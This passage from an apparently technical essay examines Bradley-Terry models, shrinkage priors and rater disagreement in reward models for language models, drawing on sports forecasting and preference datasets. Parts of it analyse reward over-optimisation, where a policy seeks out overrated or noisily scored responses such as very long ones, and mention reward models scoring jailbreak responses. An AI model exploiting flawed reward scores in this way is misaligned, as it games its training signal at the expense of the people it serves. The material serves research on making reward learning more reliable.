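English football shows the same early-season advantage over a much longer period. Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, used 10,640 matches from 28 Premier League seasons. They fitted their model to the first 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 weeks of each season and predicted the rest. The model replaces the logistic curve with a normal one, which makes little practical difference. After 10 or 15 weeks, maximum likelihood often predicted worse than a forecast that ignored the teams and used only the long-run shares of home wins, draws and away wins. Their empirical Bayes method did substantially better.

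The method estimates the spread of strengths from pairs of matches that have a team in common. If all teams were equally strong, the shared team's two results would agree (both wins or both losses) half the time. Any extra agreement shows that strengths differ. For example, if 55% of such pairs agree, the estimated standard deviation is about 0.48 on the method's strength scale. In simulations, the method predicted about as well as choosing the shrinkage by cross-validation, without repeated fitting. It also worked well when a few items were far stronger or weaker than the rest.

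Varin and Firth included a third method, a standard bias correction that acts as a light penalty and needs no tuning. It beat plain maximum likelihood in all 28 seasons at every cut-off, although the tuned shrinkage usually did better. Comparing tuned shrinkage with this correction is closer to the choice facing a developer of reward models, whose "maximum-likelihood" fit already includes some weight decay or early stopping. The fall from 24.65 to 8.82 in baseball is relative to a fit with no regularisation, so it overstates the gain a developer could expect.

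The evidence from college hockey is less favourable. About 60 teams play 30 to 40 games each, mostly within six conferences, and 16 of them enter a knockout tournament. Whelan and Wodon used each regular season to predict the tournament that followed. Over 17 tournaments of 15 games each, the Bradley-Terry model clearly beat forecasts from win ratios alone, but it was not clear whether fitting the model with a prior predicted better or worse than maximum likelihood. The prior they tested was weak, equivalent to one imaginary win and one imaginary loss per team, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

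A prior would also help less in hockey, because team strengths vary more. In a 2018 talk, *Prediction and Evaluation with Bradley-Terry*, Whelan put their typical spread at about 1, compared with 0.27 in baseball. A prior with that spread carries only about as much information as four games, so it would shrink the estimated strength of a team with 35 games by roughly a tenth. Whelan also tried a full hierarchical model, and concluded that there were too few tournament results to distinguish the modelling details and that hierarchical modelling was "harder than it looks (but maybe worth it)".

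One of the difficulties he describes could affect reward models too. Suppose one looks for the single most probable combination of strengths and spread, with a flat prior on the spread. For t teams the density contains the factor

σ^(−t) · exp(−Σλ_i² / 2σ²).

Setting every strength to zero makes the exponential equal to 1, and the first factor then grows without limit as σ approaches zero. Maximising the density therefore makes all teams identical, whatever the results. Averaging over the strengths avoids the problem, because the density is that high only in a tiny region. With a Gamma prior, the shape parameter must be at least t + 1 to prevent the collapse. For baseball the minimum is 31, and Phelan and Whelan used 60. Developers normally train a network towards a single best set of weights, so adding the prior's spread as another trainable parameter could produce the same collapse.

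Hockey results also show how uncertainty can change predictions without any shrinkage. Before a 2018 playoff series, the maximum-likelihood ratings gave Cornell an 81.7% chance of beating Quinnipiac in one game and a 91.1% chance of winning two out of three. Whelan and Wodon kept a flat prior but averaged over a normal approximation to the posterior, which lowered the chances to 80.0% and 88.2%. A more exact calculation gave almost 82% for the single game and just under 90% for the series. Uncertainty matters more for the series because if Cornell loses the first game, it was probably overrated and is more likely to lose the next. A policy that maximises the posterior mean reward gets no such correction, since averaging an uncertain reward just gives its mean.

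A study of the video game League of Legends is less informative about shrinkage. Guan and Tung (2026), in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, combined each team's recent form with a shrunken long-term strength. On held-out games, their forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.2261, compared with 0.2382 for a model based on recent form alone and 0.25 for giving each team a 50% chance. The improvement over recent form alone reflects both adding long-term strengths to the model and shrinking them.

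### From teams to responses

Preference data differ from a league's results in ways that pull in both directions.

| | Sports league | Preference data | Does shrinkage matter more or less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per item | A few dozen teams play many games each | Most responses appear in one pair | More |
| Links between items | The schedule connects the teams | Each pair stands alone | More, but shared features must do the linking |
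| Source of the outcome | The score on the field | A rater's judgement | Less, where raters make the same mistake |
| Use of the fit | Forecasting the same teams | Scoring new responses | Less, where the data already fix the weights |
| Search for high scores | None | The policy looks for them | More |

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out the first difference from chess, which has far fewer players than games. By the formula above, a response compared once with an opponent of known strength would get only a fifth of its estimate from its own result with a spread of 1, and less than 2% with baseball's spread. The rest comes from the prior, so its spread matters a great deal, but the spread is also hardest to estimate when responses have so few comparisons. Varin and Firth's method needs items that appear in at least two comparisons. Without any, the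 version they recommend for sparse data would set the spread to zero and make all responses equal. Their simulation closest to preference data has 20 items with four comparisons each. In it, their method still did relatively well, while maximum likelihood did too badly to plot.

For baseball, one solution to this problem is to use the previous season's spread, which is reasonable because the spread changes little from year to year. A developer could likewise use the spread from an earlier preference dataset, but would need some reason to think the two datasets were alike, since spreads can differ widely. Hockey's, for example, is nearly four times baseball's.

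The lack of links between pairs limits what shrinkage can do, even when the spread is known. In a league, a win over a strong team counts for more because other games show how strong that team is. When no response appears in more than one pair, the fit gives every winner the same strength. A reordering like the one that moved Los Angeles above Cleveland then has to come from the reward network, through features that responses share.

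Sports forecasts also predict the result itself, so a lucky win still counts as a win, and luck tends to even out over a season. Sun and colleagues derive the conditions needed for raters' choices to behave the same way. They assume that each rater adds a personal bias to the true reward of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry model follows if the difference between the two biases varies across raters according to a logistic distribution centred on zero. Individual biases then act like luck, and shrinkage helps as it does in baseball. If most raters share a bias towards the same kind of response, the distribution is no longer centred on zero and the shared bias becomes part of the fitted reward. Shrinkage then offers little help, because the prior's influence fades as comparisons accumulate, as it does by August in a baseball season.

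A team that joins a league has no results, so a fair prior starts it at the average. Sun and colleagues point out that analysts who want a better forecast use what they know about the newcomer, such as its players or funding. A reward model has to do this for every new response, and fairness is no reason to start responses at the average. The shrinkage then applies to the feature weights and barely changes those that the data already determine well, as in the earlier example of length. Testing is also harder. Glickman advises matching the held-out data to the prediction task, by holding out single games to forecast a season but all the games of selected teams to predict newcomers. Tuning the prior on randomly held-out pairs is equivalent to holding out single games, so the resulting amount of shrinkage may not suit the responses that an optimised policy produces.

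Search makes each error more harmful. One badly overrated response can become the output in best-of-n sampling, whereas one badly overrated team contributes only a thirtieth of the average error in the baseball test. An overrated team also keeps playing, and its losses bring its rating down. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that learning from a fixed set of preferences may lose this ability to correct errors. Unless developers collect new comparisons, an overrated response keeps its high score however often the policy produces it.

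## Evidence on how human raters judge

A preference label records one person's opinion, and someone else, or the same person a week later, might have chosen the other response. The Bradley-Terry model treats both kinds of disagreement as chance. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, 27% of the labels should favour B, whoever gives them.

At least four things can produce those labels. Raters slip, meaning they would choose differently on a second look. They differ in slope, so some notice differences in quality that others miss. They may hold stable but opposed views of what makes a response better. Their judgement may also drift during the work, for instance as they tire. A hierarchical model can represent some of these effects but not others, so their relative sizes matter.

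Most of the evidence comes from a few recent datasets that record which rater gave each label. In PRISM, people rated up to four responses on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued talking to the model they had rated highest (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026). MultiPref has four people's judgements of each pair and, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), contains 10,461 pairs. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked raters in five countries to pick the best of four responses (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked people only how harmful a prompt was, so the data contain no preferences between responses. HH, an older dataset from Anthropic, is included for comparison.

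| Dataset | Judgements | Traceable to raters? | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 comparisons | No | 1 |
| PRISM | 68,371 ratings of responses | Yes | 1 |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | Yes | 4 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | Yes | 10 or more for 2,582 prompts |
| PluriHarms | 15,000 ratings of prompts | Yes | 100 |

### Slips

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest with real preference pairs. People compared two answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Raters could also answer "about the same", and a change to that answer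 seems to have counted as a mismatch, so outright reversals were probably rarer than 32%.

If all the pairs were equally hard, a 68% agreement rate would mean that raters picked their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An 80% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

A larger study used moral choices instead of model responses. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. The 20% figure again corresponds to two answers to the same case matching 68% of the time. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's other choices,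 and found that people were less consistent on the repeated cases where the two patients' fitted scores were close.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model already predicts that raters will make slips, and more of them on close pairs, so it needs no extra parameters to account for them. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found this pattern between people as well. A single rater picked the same text response as a panel of eight to ten people 61% of the time overall, but only 49% of the time on the fifth of prompts where the panel was most evenly split, and 78% on the fifth where it was most united.

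Numerical ratings look less stable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But some of this instability may be day-to-day changes in how generous a rater is, which cancel in a comparison because they shift both ratings equally.

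### Differences in slope

These datasets do not directly measure how widely slopes vary. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of slope and reward gap, so a rater who gives the same answer 95% of the time may have a steep slope or may see a bigger difference between those two responses. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), another study of repeated kidney choices, reported that individuals' stability on controversial cases ranged from 50% to 100%, which could reflect different slopes, different values or the small number of repeats. To isolate slopes, a model has to assume that raters share the same underlying rewards and compare their choices across many pairs.

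Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make the slope a function of the rater's characteristics, such as age. Unlike the slopes in the hierarchical model described earlier, theirs can be zero or negative. They fix one part of the function in advance to set the scale. Allowing negative slopes means the sign must be fixed too, because reversing the signs of all slopes and rewards leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

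Raters' characteristics may not predict their slopes well, however. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained little or none of the difference in how consistently PluriHarms raters judged harm. If the same holds for preference pairs, a model has to learn each slope from that rater's own labels, and many raters give few. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that the median rater made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Suppose slopes average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical reward gap is one point, and the rewards are already known. The pooling formula then puts a weight of about 0.48 on the PRISM rater's own record and 0.77 on the Community Alignment rater's. The assumed spread is a guess, but with this few comparisons per rater, partial pooling would noticeably change the slope estimates.

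### Stable disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five raters per pair. These figures exclude pairs where every rater had only a slight preference or none. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

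The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, and outright errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement reflects personal taste or an ambiguous request rather than rater mistakes.

The disagreement rates alone do not establish stable disagreement. If four raters had identical tastes and each slipped 20% of the time, at least one would dissent on 59% of pairs. Even with a 10% slip rate, at least one would dissent on 34%. The comparison is rough because the retest used different pairs and a different scale, but slips could account for much of the 39%. The main evidence for stable disagreement is therefore the researchers' reading of the samples, and they inferred the causes from the text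 without asking the raters.

Looking at one person's choices across many prompts is a better test. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, showing each person 20 everyday prompts with responses written to reflect different values. Within every country, people's average choices varied widely on two dimensions, traditional versus secular and security versus self-expression. Some of this variation must be chance, since each person made only about 14 choices across the two dimensions, but the sample is large and a substantial minority leaned clearly in each direction.

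They also found that ordinary preference data can hide such differences. When they sampled four answers to a prompt from one of 21 language models, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer leaning towards traditional values, or none leaning towards security. Raters cannot reveal a disagreement about a value if the responses do not differ on it, so a dataset's agreement rate depends on the responses as well as the raters.

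In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when traits could interact with each other. These traits predict how harshly a person rates prompts in general, and that harshness would cancel in a comparison. A trait would still affect comparisons if it changed how strongly someone reacts to a particular kind of harm. Li and colleagues found several such effects, but they were small, even though the team had deliberately chosen borderline prompts.

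A population of positive slopes cannot represent opposed tastes. Suppose most raters prefer longer answers and one consistently prefers shorter ones. The model can at best give that rater a slope near zero, which treats a clear preference as guesswork and largely ignores it. Allowing negative slopes does not solve the problem, because they reverse every judgement, so the model would predict that the rater also prefers false answers. A hierarchical model can represent the disagreement if each rater has their own weight on each feature, drawn from a population of weights. That model needs more data per rater, and the developer still has to decide whose reward the policy should maximise.

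### What a pooled fit learns

Most reward models make that decision implicitly, by fitting one reward to everyone's labels. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed how such a fit handles hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They showed that the fit ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response, if labels are unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random, and each response has its own reward with a quadratic penalty on its size.

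Suppose two groups of raters rank three responses without making mistakes. Sixty per cent of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Share preferring it to each alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

The model ranks B first, although a majority of raters prefers A to either alternative. With A's reward set to zero, the maximum-likelihood rewards are 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but only 40% do. More labels would not correct this, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number.

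Shrinkage does not correct it either. The theorem holds for a quadratic penalty of any strength, and so for the matching normal prior. A stronger prior moves the three rewards closer together but leaves B first. However, the choice of pairs can change the winner. If the dataset contained no comparisons between B and C, A would lead both by 0.41.

B may be the right answer. Suppose the majority values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 2 and 1. The average reward is then 6 for A and 1.4 for B. If the majority's values were 2, 1 and 0 and the minority's were 0, 10 and 1, the averages would be 1.2 for A and 4.6 for B. Raters would make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average reward from comparisons with hidden context. A hierarchical model given each rater's group would recover the two rankings,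 but not which group cared more. Even if raters sometimes made mistakes, their consistency would reveal only the slope of the choice curve multiplied by the gap in reward.

Raters' accidental mistakes are less of a problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a fitted Bradley-Terry model normally ranks responses by their average reward if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response.

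One study tested the effect of hidden context using the HH dataset, where raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Reward models then compared pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, one trained only on the harmlessness labels 4%, and one trained on both 25%. The researchers also trained a model on both that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, and scored responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution. This lowered the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The spread of that distribution measures disagreement, which remains as more labels are collected. The posterior variance of a single pooled reward shrinks with more labels, so a penalty based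 on it would eventually become too small to account for the disagreement.

Pooled reward models are also too confident on divisive pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, a Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority votes gave its preferred response an average 79% chance of being chosen over the other when the raters agreed. Training on every individual label lowered this to 67%. Both versions were about as confident on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs where they agreed.

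### Telling disagreement from noise

Suppose 70% of raters choose A over B. Each rater might have a 70% chance of choosing A, or 70% of raters might always choose A while the rest always choose B. We can't distinguish these cases with one label per pair, or even with labels from several raters, because two randomly chosen raters would agree 58% of the time in either case. To distinguish them, we need the same rater to judge the same pair again. The rater's two judgments would match 58% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

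Raters rarely judge the same pair twice. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because more widely used datasets lack such repeats. A model can instead estimate a rater's consistency across different pairs, since someone who prefers short answers should choose them on other prompts too. This requires data that identify which labels came from the same person.

HH has one rater per prompt and no rater identities, so it supports neither approach. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally included only labels aggregated across raters, until *Diverging Preferences* released the individual ones. A hierarchical model fitted to anonymous single labels can still place a prior on the reward weights, but the labels add no information about rater slopes or tastes beyond what the prior assumes. PRISM has rater identities but only one rater per prompt, so separating tastes from topics depends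 on features shared across prompts. Community Alignment has both identities and overlapping raters on part of its data, so it is better suited to a full hierarchical fit.

### Cycles

No set of rewards can represent a stable preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. The Bradley-Terry fit to such a cycle gives all three responses the same reward. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) explains how one careful rater could produce a cycle by changing criteria, for example by judging the first two pairs on grammar and the third on fluency.

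Majority preferences can also form a cycle when no individual rater's preferences do. If a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) estimates how often this might happen by drawing the shares of the six possible rankings at random. About 6% of the draws produced a majority cycle. Real raters' rankings are not random draws, so the 6% figure is an illustration, not a measured rate.

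The main rater datasets cannot show how often human preferences form cycles. Scores on a scale always form an order, so PRISM's ratings cannot contain a cycle. Community Alignment's raters choose the best of four responses and leave the other three unranked. MultiPref has only about two pairs per prompt, and a cycle needs three. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) train models on cyclic preferences, but both construct the cycles from ratings of honesty, helpfulness and similar qualities, using a different quality to compare each pair.

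Even in a dataset with all three pairs, random variation in a rater's choices can also produce cycles. A rater who finds three responses equally good and chooses at random produces a cycle a quarter of the time. If the best response beats the middle one 80% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model still predicts a cycle in 7.5% of cases. Cycles are therefore evidence against the model only if they occur more often than it predicts.

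### Preferences that may not exist

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences before choosing how to combine them. Drawing on survey research, they distinguish genuine preferences from answers given without an opinion, opinions formed on the spot, and answers caused by a faulty question or interface. They classified 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 reflected no real opinion. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportion cannot be used to estimate how common such answers are.

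When PluriHarms raters scored two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. However, this result comes from only three pairs of prompts and concerns harm ratings.

They also answer the objection that a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model could absorb these problems as noise. Their main empirical point is that inconsistency is systematically associated with lower harm scores. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern could come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A rater's general tendency to give lower scores would also cancel out when that rater compares two responses. The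 result is a reason for caution about averaging harm ratings, but it does not show that preference pairs are biased in the same way.

The Bradley-Terry model can represent some of what Ghafouri and colleagues describe when raters compare pairs. A rater with no opinion who chooses at random behaves as if the two responses had equal rewards. The model has more difficulty with raters who interpret the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may be consistent. A hierarchical model with individual weights would treat this as a difference in taste, though clearer instructions might be a better remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency improves a reward model.

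### Drift during the work

The kidney study provides some evidence that judgements change over time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, over up to two weeks. Some people seemed to simplify their rule by considering fewer patient features, while others became more erratic. A hierarchical model with one fixed slope and one fixed set of weights per rater cannot represent either change, but a developer with timestamps could let the slope and weights vary by session.

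Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful or distressing work could make raters' preferences drift towards responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they present the effect on preference labels as a hypothesis. They calculate that if strain affected 20% of labels and raised the chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points, an even split between two responses would become 53 to 47 in favour of the comforting one, and the fitted reward gap would be 0.12. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, this gap would multiply the optimal policy's odds of producing the comforting response rather than the other by 3.3.

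Shrinkage would not remove a shift common to the whole workforce, just as it would not remove any other bias that raters share. Shared working conditions could also make the posterior too narrow. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, so the labels carry only as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. A standard hierarchical model treats all 1,000 as independent draws from the population, so it would greatly understate the uncertainty unless it included an effect for each group. The correlation of 0.1 is illustrative, since no one has measured it among preference raters. Testing whether preferences change as raters see more distressing material would require each rater's work history, which the companies that collect the labels do not publish.

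## Theory: when shrinkage changes what the policy selects

Even if raters share no bias, an estimated reward can be wrong because it is based on few comparisons. These errors matter most when someone picks the response with the highest estimate, since a response can rank first because it is good or because it is overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in decision analysis, where people choose the option with the highest estimated value.

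In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler give it as 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. They had previously printed 0.22 and 0.05 because of a faulty simulation.

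*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on the same problem, points out that the option with the highest estimate can be the best one available even if that estimate is too optimistic. For a reward model, this means an inflated score does no harm if the policy still produces the right response.

### Why a posterior mean needs no correction

Let m_i be the posterior mean of response i's reward, meaning its average given all the data. Suppose some rule uses the same data to pick a response J. Given the data, the average true reward of J is m_J by definition. Averaging over possible datasets gives

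average of r_J = average of m_J,

whatever the rule was. Picking the highest posterior mean therefore causes no disappointment on average, and no other rule based on the same data can do better.

Aouad and colleagues apply this identity to policies. If the proxy is the posterior mean, a policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward. The policy that maximises the proxy within a KL limit therefore also has the highest expected gold reward, given the data, of any policy within that limit. Raising the limit cannot lower this maximum, so over-optimisation does not happen on average if the model is right.

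Suppose a policy samples 100 responses to a prompt, with true rewards drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each estimate adds independent noise, also with variance 1. The highest estimate averages 3.55, but that response's true reward averages only 1.77. Shrinkage multiplies every estimate by the pooling weight, 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the posterior mean for that response also averages 1.77 and no longer overstates its reward on average. But halving all 100 estimates doesn't change their order, so the policy still selects the same response and gets the same true reward.

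The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that this immunity to selection looks odd, since other statistical methods need a correction when the analyst chooses what to estimate after seeing the data. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated it with simulated drug tests. He drew ten true effects with variance 1, added noise with variance 4, and kept either a random drug or the one with the highest result. The true effect rose by 0.19 per unit of observed effect among the random drugs and by 0.20 among those with the highest result, against a theoretical value of 0.2 for both. An observed effect of 5 therefore implies a true effect of about 1, whether or not the drug was chosen for having the highest result.

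The immunity depends on having the right prior. In the example with 100 responses, suppose the developer assumes the true rewards have variance 4 when the variance is actually 1. The weight becomes 0.8, and the posterior mean of the top response averages 2.84, which is 1.07 too high. For a response picked at random, the same mistake would cause no error on average. García Rasines makes the general point in the lecture notes *Selective Inference* that selection increases the influence of the prior. A very wide prior amounts to assuming that selection hardly matters, even though it may look neutral. In the discussion of Senn (2013), *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, Dawid himself warns that optimising over the data can lead to "formal posterior inferences you simply should not believe".

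Empirical Bayes reduces this risk by estimating the prior from the data. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a version that does not require the prior to have any particular shape. If an estimate e has normal error with variance V, its posterior mean is

e + V · (d/de) log f(e),

where f is the density of all the estimates together. If f is normal with variance τ² + V, this reduces to the usual weight τ²/(τ² + V). The formula works well where there are many estimates with a known error variance. A reward model can score as many responses as one likes, but the scores do not come with a V.

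Statisticians disagree about how far the immunity extends. *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection* (Harville, 2022) challenges it for data that an analyst sees only if the values fall within a known range. García Rasines explains Daniel Yekutieli's way of separating the cases. Suppose a university knows only the exam grades of the students it admitted. It can estimate an admitted student's ability in the usual way, but to estimate the average ability at the student's school it must allow for the missing grades. Best-of-n sampling is like estimating the student's ability, because each response has its own reward and the reward model scores all n. A developer who trains ten reward models and keeps only the one with the most favourable results is closer to the university estimating the school's average.

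### Equal weights

The result for 100 responses holds whenever all the estimates have the same weight and the same prior mean, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Similarly, Raj proves that multiplying a reward by a rater's positive slope and adding an offset never changes the best response in a list. In his PRISM data, the share of pairs ordered correctly was 68.34% with or without shrinkage, even though one of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope.

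Reinforcement learning does respond to the size of the scores. But with a common weight w, the objective from the first section becomes

average of w·r − β·KL = w · (average of r − (β/w)·KL).

The outer w does not affect which policy is best, so halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient β.

We can calculate this exactly if the scores under the starting policy are normal. Suppose again that true reward and noise both have variance 1. The optimal policy for the raw estimates gains 1/β in gold reward at a KL divergence of 1/β², so the gain is always the square root of the divergence. With β = 0.5, the raw estimates give a gain of 2 at a divergence of 4, and the posterior means give a gain of 1 at a divergence of 1. Both points lie on the same curve, so shrinkage has only made the policy stop earlier, much as a stronger KL penalty did in the experiments by Gao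 and colleagues.

Stopping earlier is useful if β reflects the actual harm of moving away from the starting policy. At β = 0.5, the gain minus this harm is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 for the raw estimates and 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the posterior means, the highest value on this curve. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best would find the same point without shrinkage.

### Unequal weights

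Shrinkage can change which response the policy selects when some rewards are estimated more precisely than others. Suppose the reward estimates have noise variance 0.1 for 50 of the 100 responses and 9 for the other 50. The true rewards still have variance 1 in both groups.

| | Noise variance | Weight | Highest raw estimate, on average | Its average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 well-measured responses | 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.36 | 2.14 |
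| 50 poorly measured responses | 9 | 0.10 | 7.11 | 0.71 |

The highest raw estimate nearly always comes from the poorly measured group, so best-of-n on the raw estimates picks a response worth about 0.7. The posterior means in that group rarely get far above 0.7, so best-of-n on the posterior means nearly always picks a response from the well-measured group, worth about 2.1. With a perfect judge, the chosen response would be worth 2.5 on average.

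Unequal noise, unlike equal noise, can also produce the hump described in the first section. Suppose a tenth of the responses a policy samples are poorly measured. At n = 20, selecting on raw estimates gives an average true reward of about 1.2. At n = 100 this falls to about 0.8, because the sample now contains around ten poorly measured responses and one of them usually has the highest estimate. In this example, selecting on posterior means from a correct Bayesian fit removes over-optimisation completely, with average true reward rising from about 1.7 at n = 20 to about 2.4 at n = 100.

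The prior's spread now affects the choice as well as the forecast. In the even split, if the developer assumes that the true rewards have a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1, the poorly measured responses get a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.10, so they often win. The chosen response is then worth about 1.7 on average instead of 2.1. Even a rather bad prior does much better than none here, but it loses part of the gain.

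Responses can also swap ranks if the fit pulls them towards different means. Suppose two responses have estimates of 3.0 and 2.8, both with a weight of 0.5. If the first belongs to a group that averages 0 and the second to a group that averages 2, their posterior means are 1.5 and 2.4, so the second ranks higher. The fit has to learn the group means as well as the individual rewards, and the result can depend heavily on how the prior divides the variation between and within groups. Senn gives a formula for a drug with an observed effect of 3, where related drugs average 1, the noise variance is 0.5 and the total prior variance is 1. With no groups in the prior, the posterior mean is 2. With 100 drugs in the group, the formula gives about 1.0 if all the prior variation is between groups, and about 2.2 if four-fifths of it is within groups.

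A developer would therefore need to know which scores are poorly supported, or which kinds of response tend to be bad. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss gives only a single score per response, so the developer would have to get either piece of information from the posterior.

### Different weights for different prompts

A hierarchical fit could shrink rewards more for prompts that resemble very few of those in the preference data. If the rewards for all responses to a given prompt shrink by the same factor, their order does not change, and best-of-n with a fixed n picks the same responses as it would without shrinkage.

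Reinforcement learning applies a single KL penalty coefficient β to all prompts, so shrinkage can change the policy. For normally distributed scores, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy on a prompt is the variance of that prompt's scores divided by 2β². Noise adds to the variance of the raw scores, so the policy moves furthest on the prompts where the reward model is least reliable.

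Suppose true rewards have variance 1 on two prompts, while the noise variance is 0.25 on the first and 4 on the second. The raw estimates have variances of 1.25 and 5, so the second prompt accounts for 80% of the total divergence. The posterior means have variances of 0.8 and 0.2, which reduces the second prompt's share to 20%. If β is set so that the divergence averages 1 across the two prompts, the gold reward rises by an average of 0.8 with the raw estimates and 1.0 with the posterior means. Tuning a single β for the raw estimates could not produce this improvement, because changing β scales the divergence on both prompts by the same factor.

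### Responses unlike the training data

In these examples every response had its own estimate and its own noise. An optimised policy mostly produces responses that nobody has compared. If the model treats the reward of each new response as independent of all the others, its posterior mean is simply the prior mean. A new response then scores as average, and the policy has no reason to seek it out. (It is not penalised either, which would take a separate rule.)

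A reward model with a linear final layer behaves differently, because it applies the learned weights to a new response however unusual its features are. For example, suppose a model has two features, length and writing in verse, and a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 on each weight. Length varies in thousands of training pairs, so its estimated weight of 1 has a sampling variance of 0.01. Verse appears in very few pairs, so its estimated weight of 3 has a sampling variance of 9. Shrinkage reduces the length weight to 0.99 and the verse weight to 0.3.

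| Response | Raw score | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of verse | 3 | 0.3 |
| Two units of length | 2 | 1.98 |
| Ten units of length | 10 | 9.9 |

Shrinkage changes which of the first two responses wins, probably for the better. But the very long response easily beats both with or without shrinkage, as in the earlier example of length.

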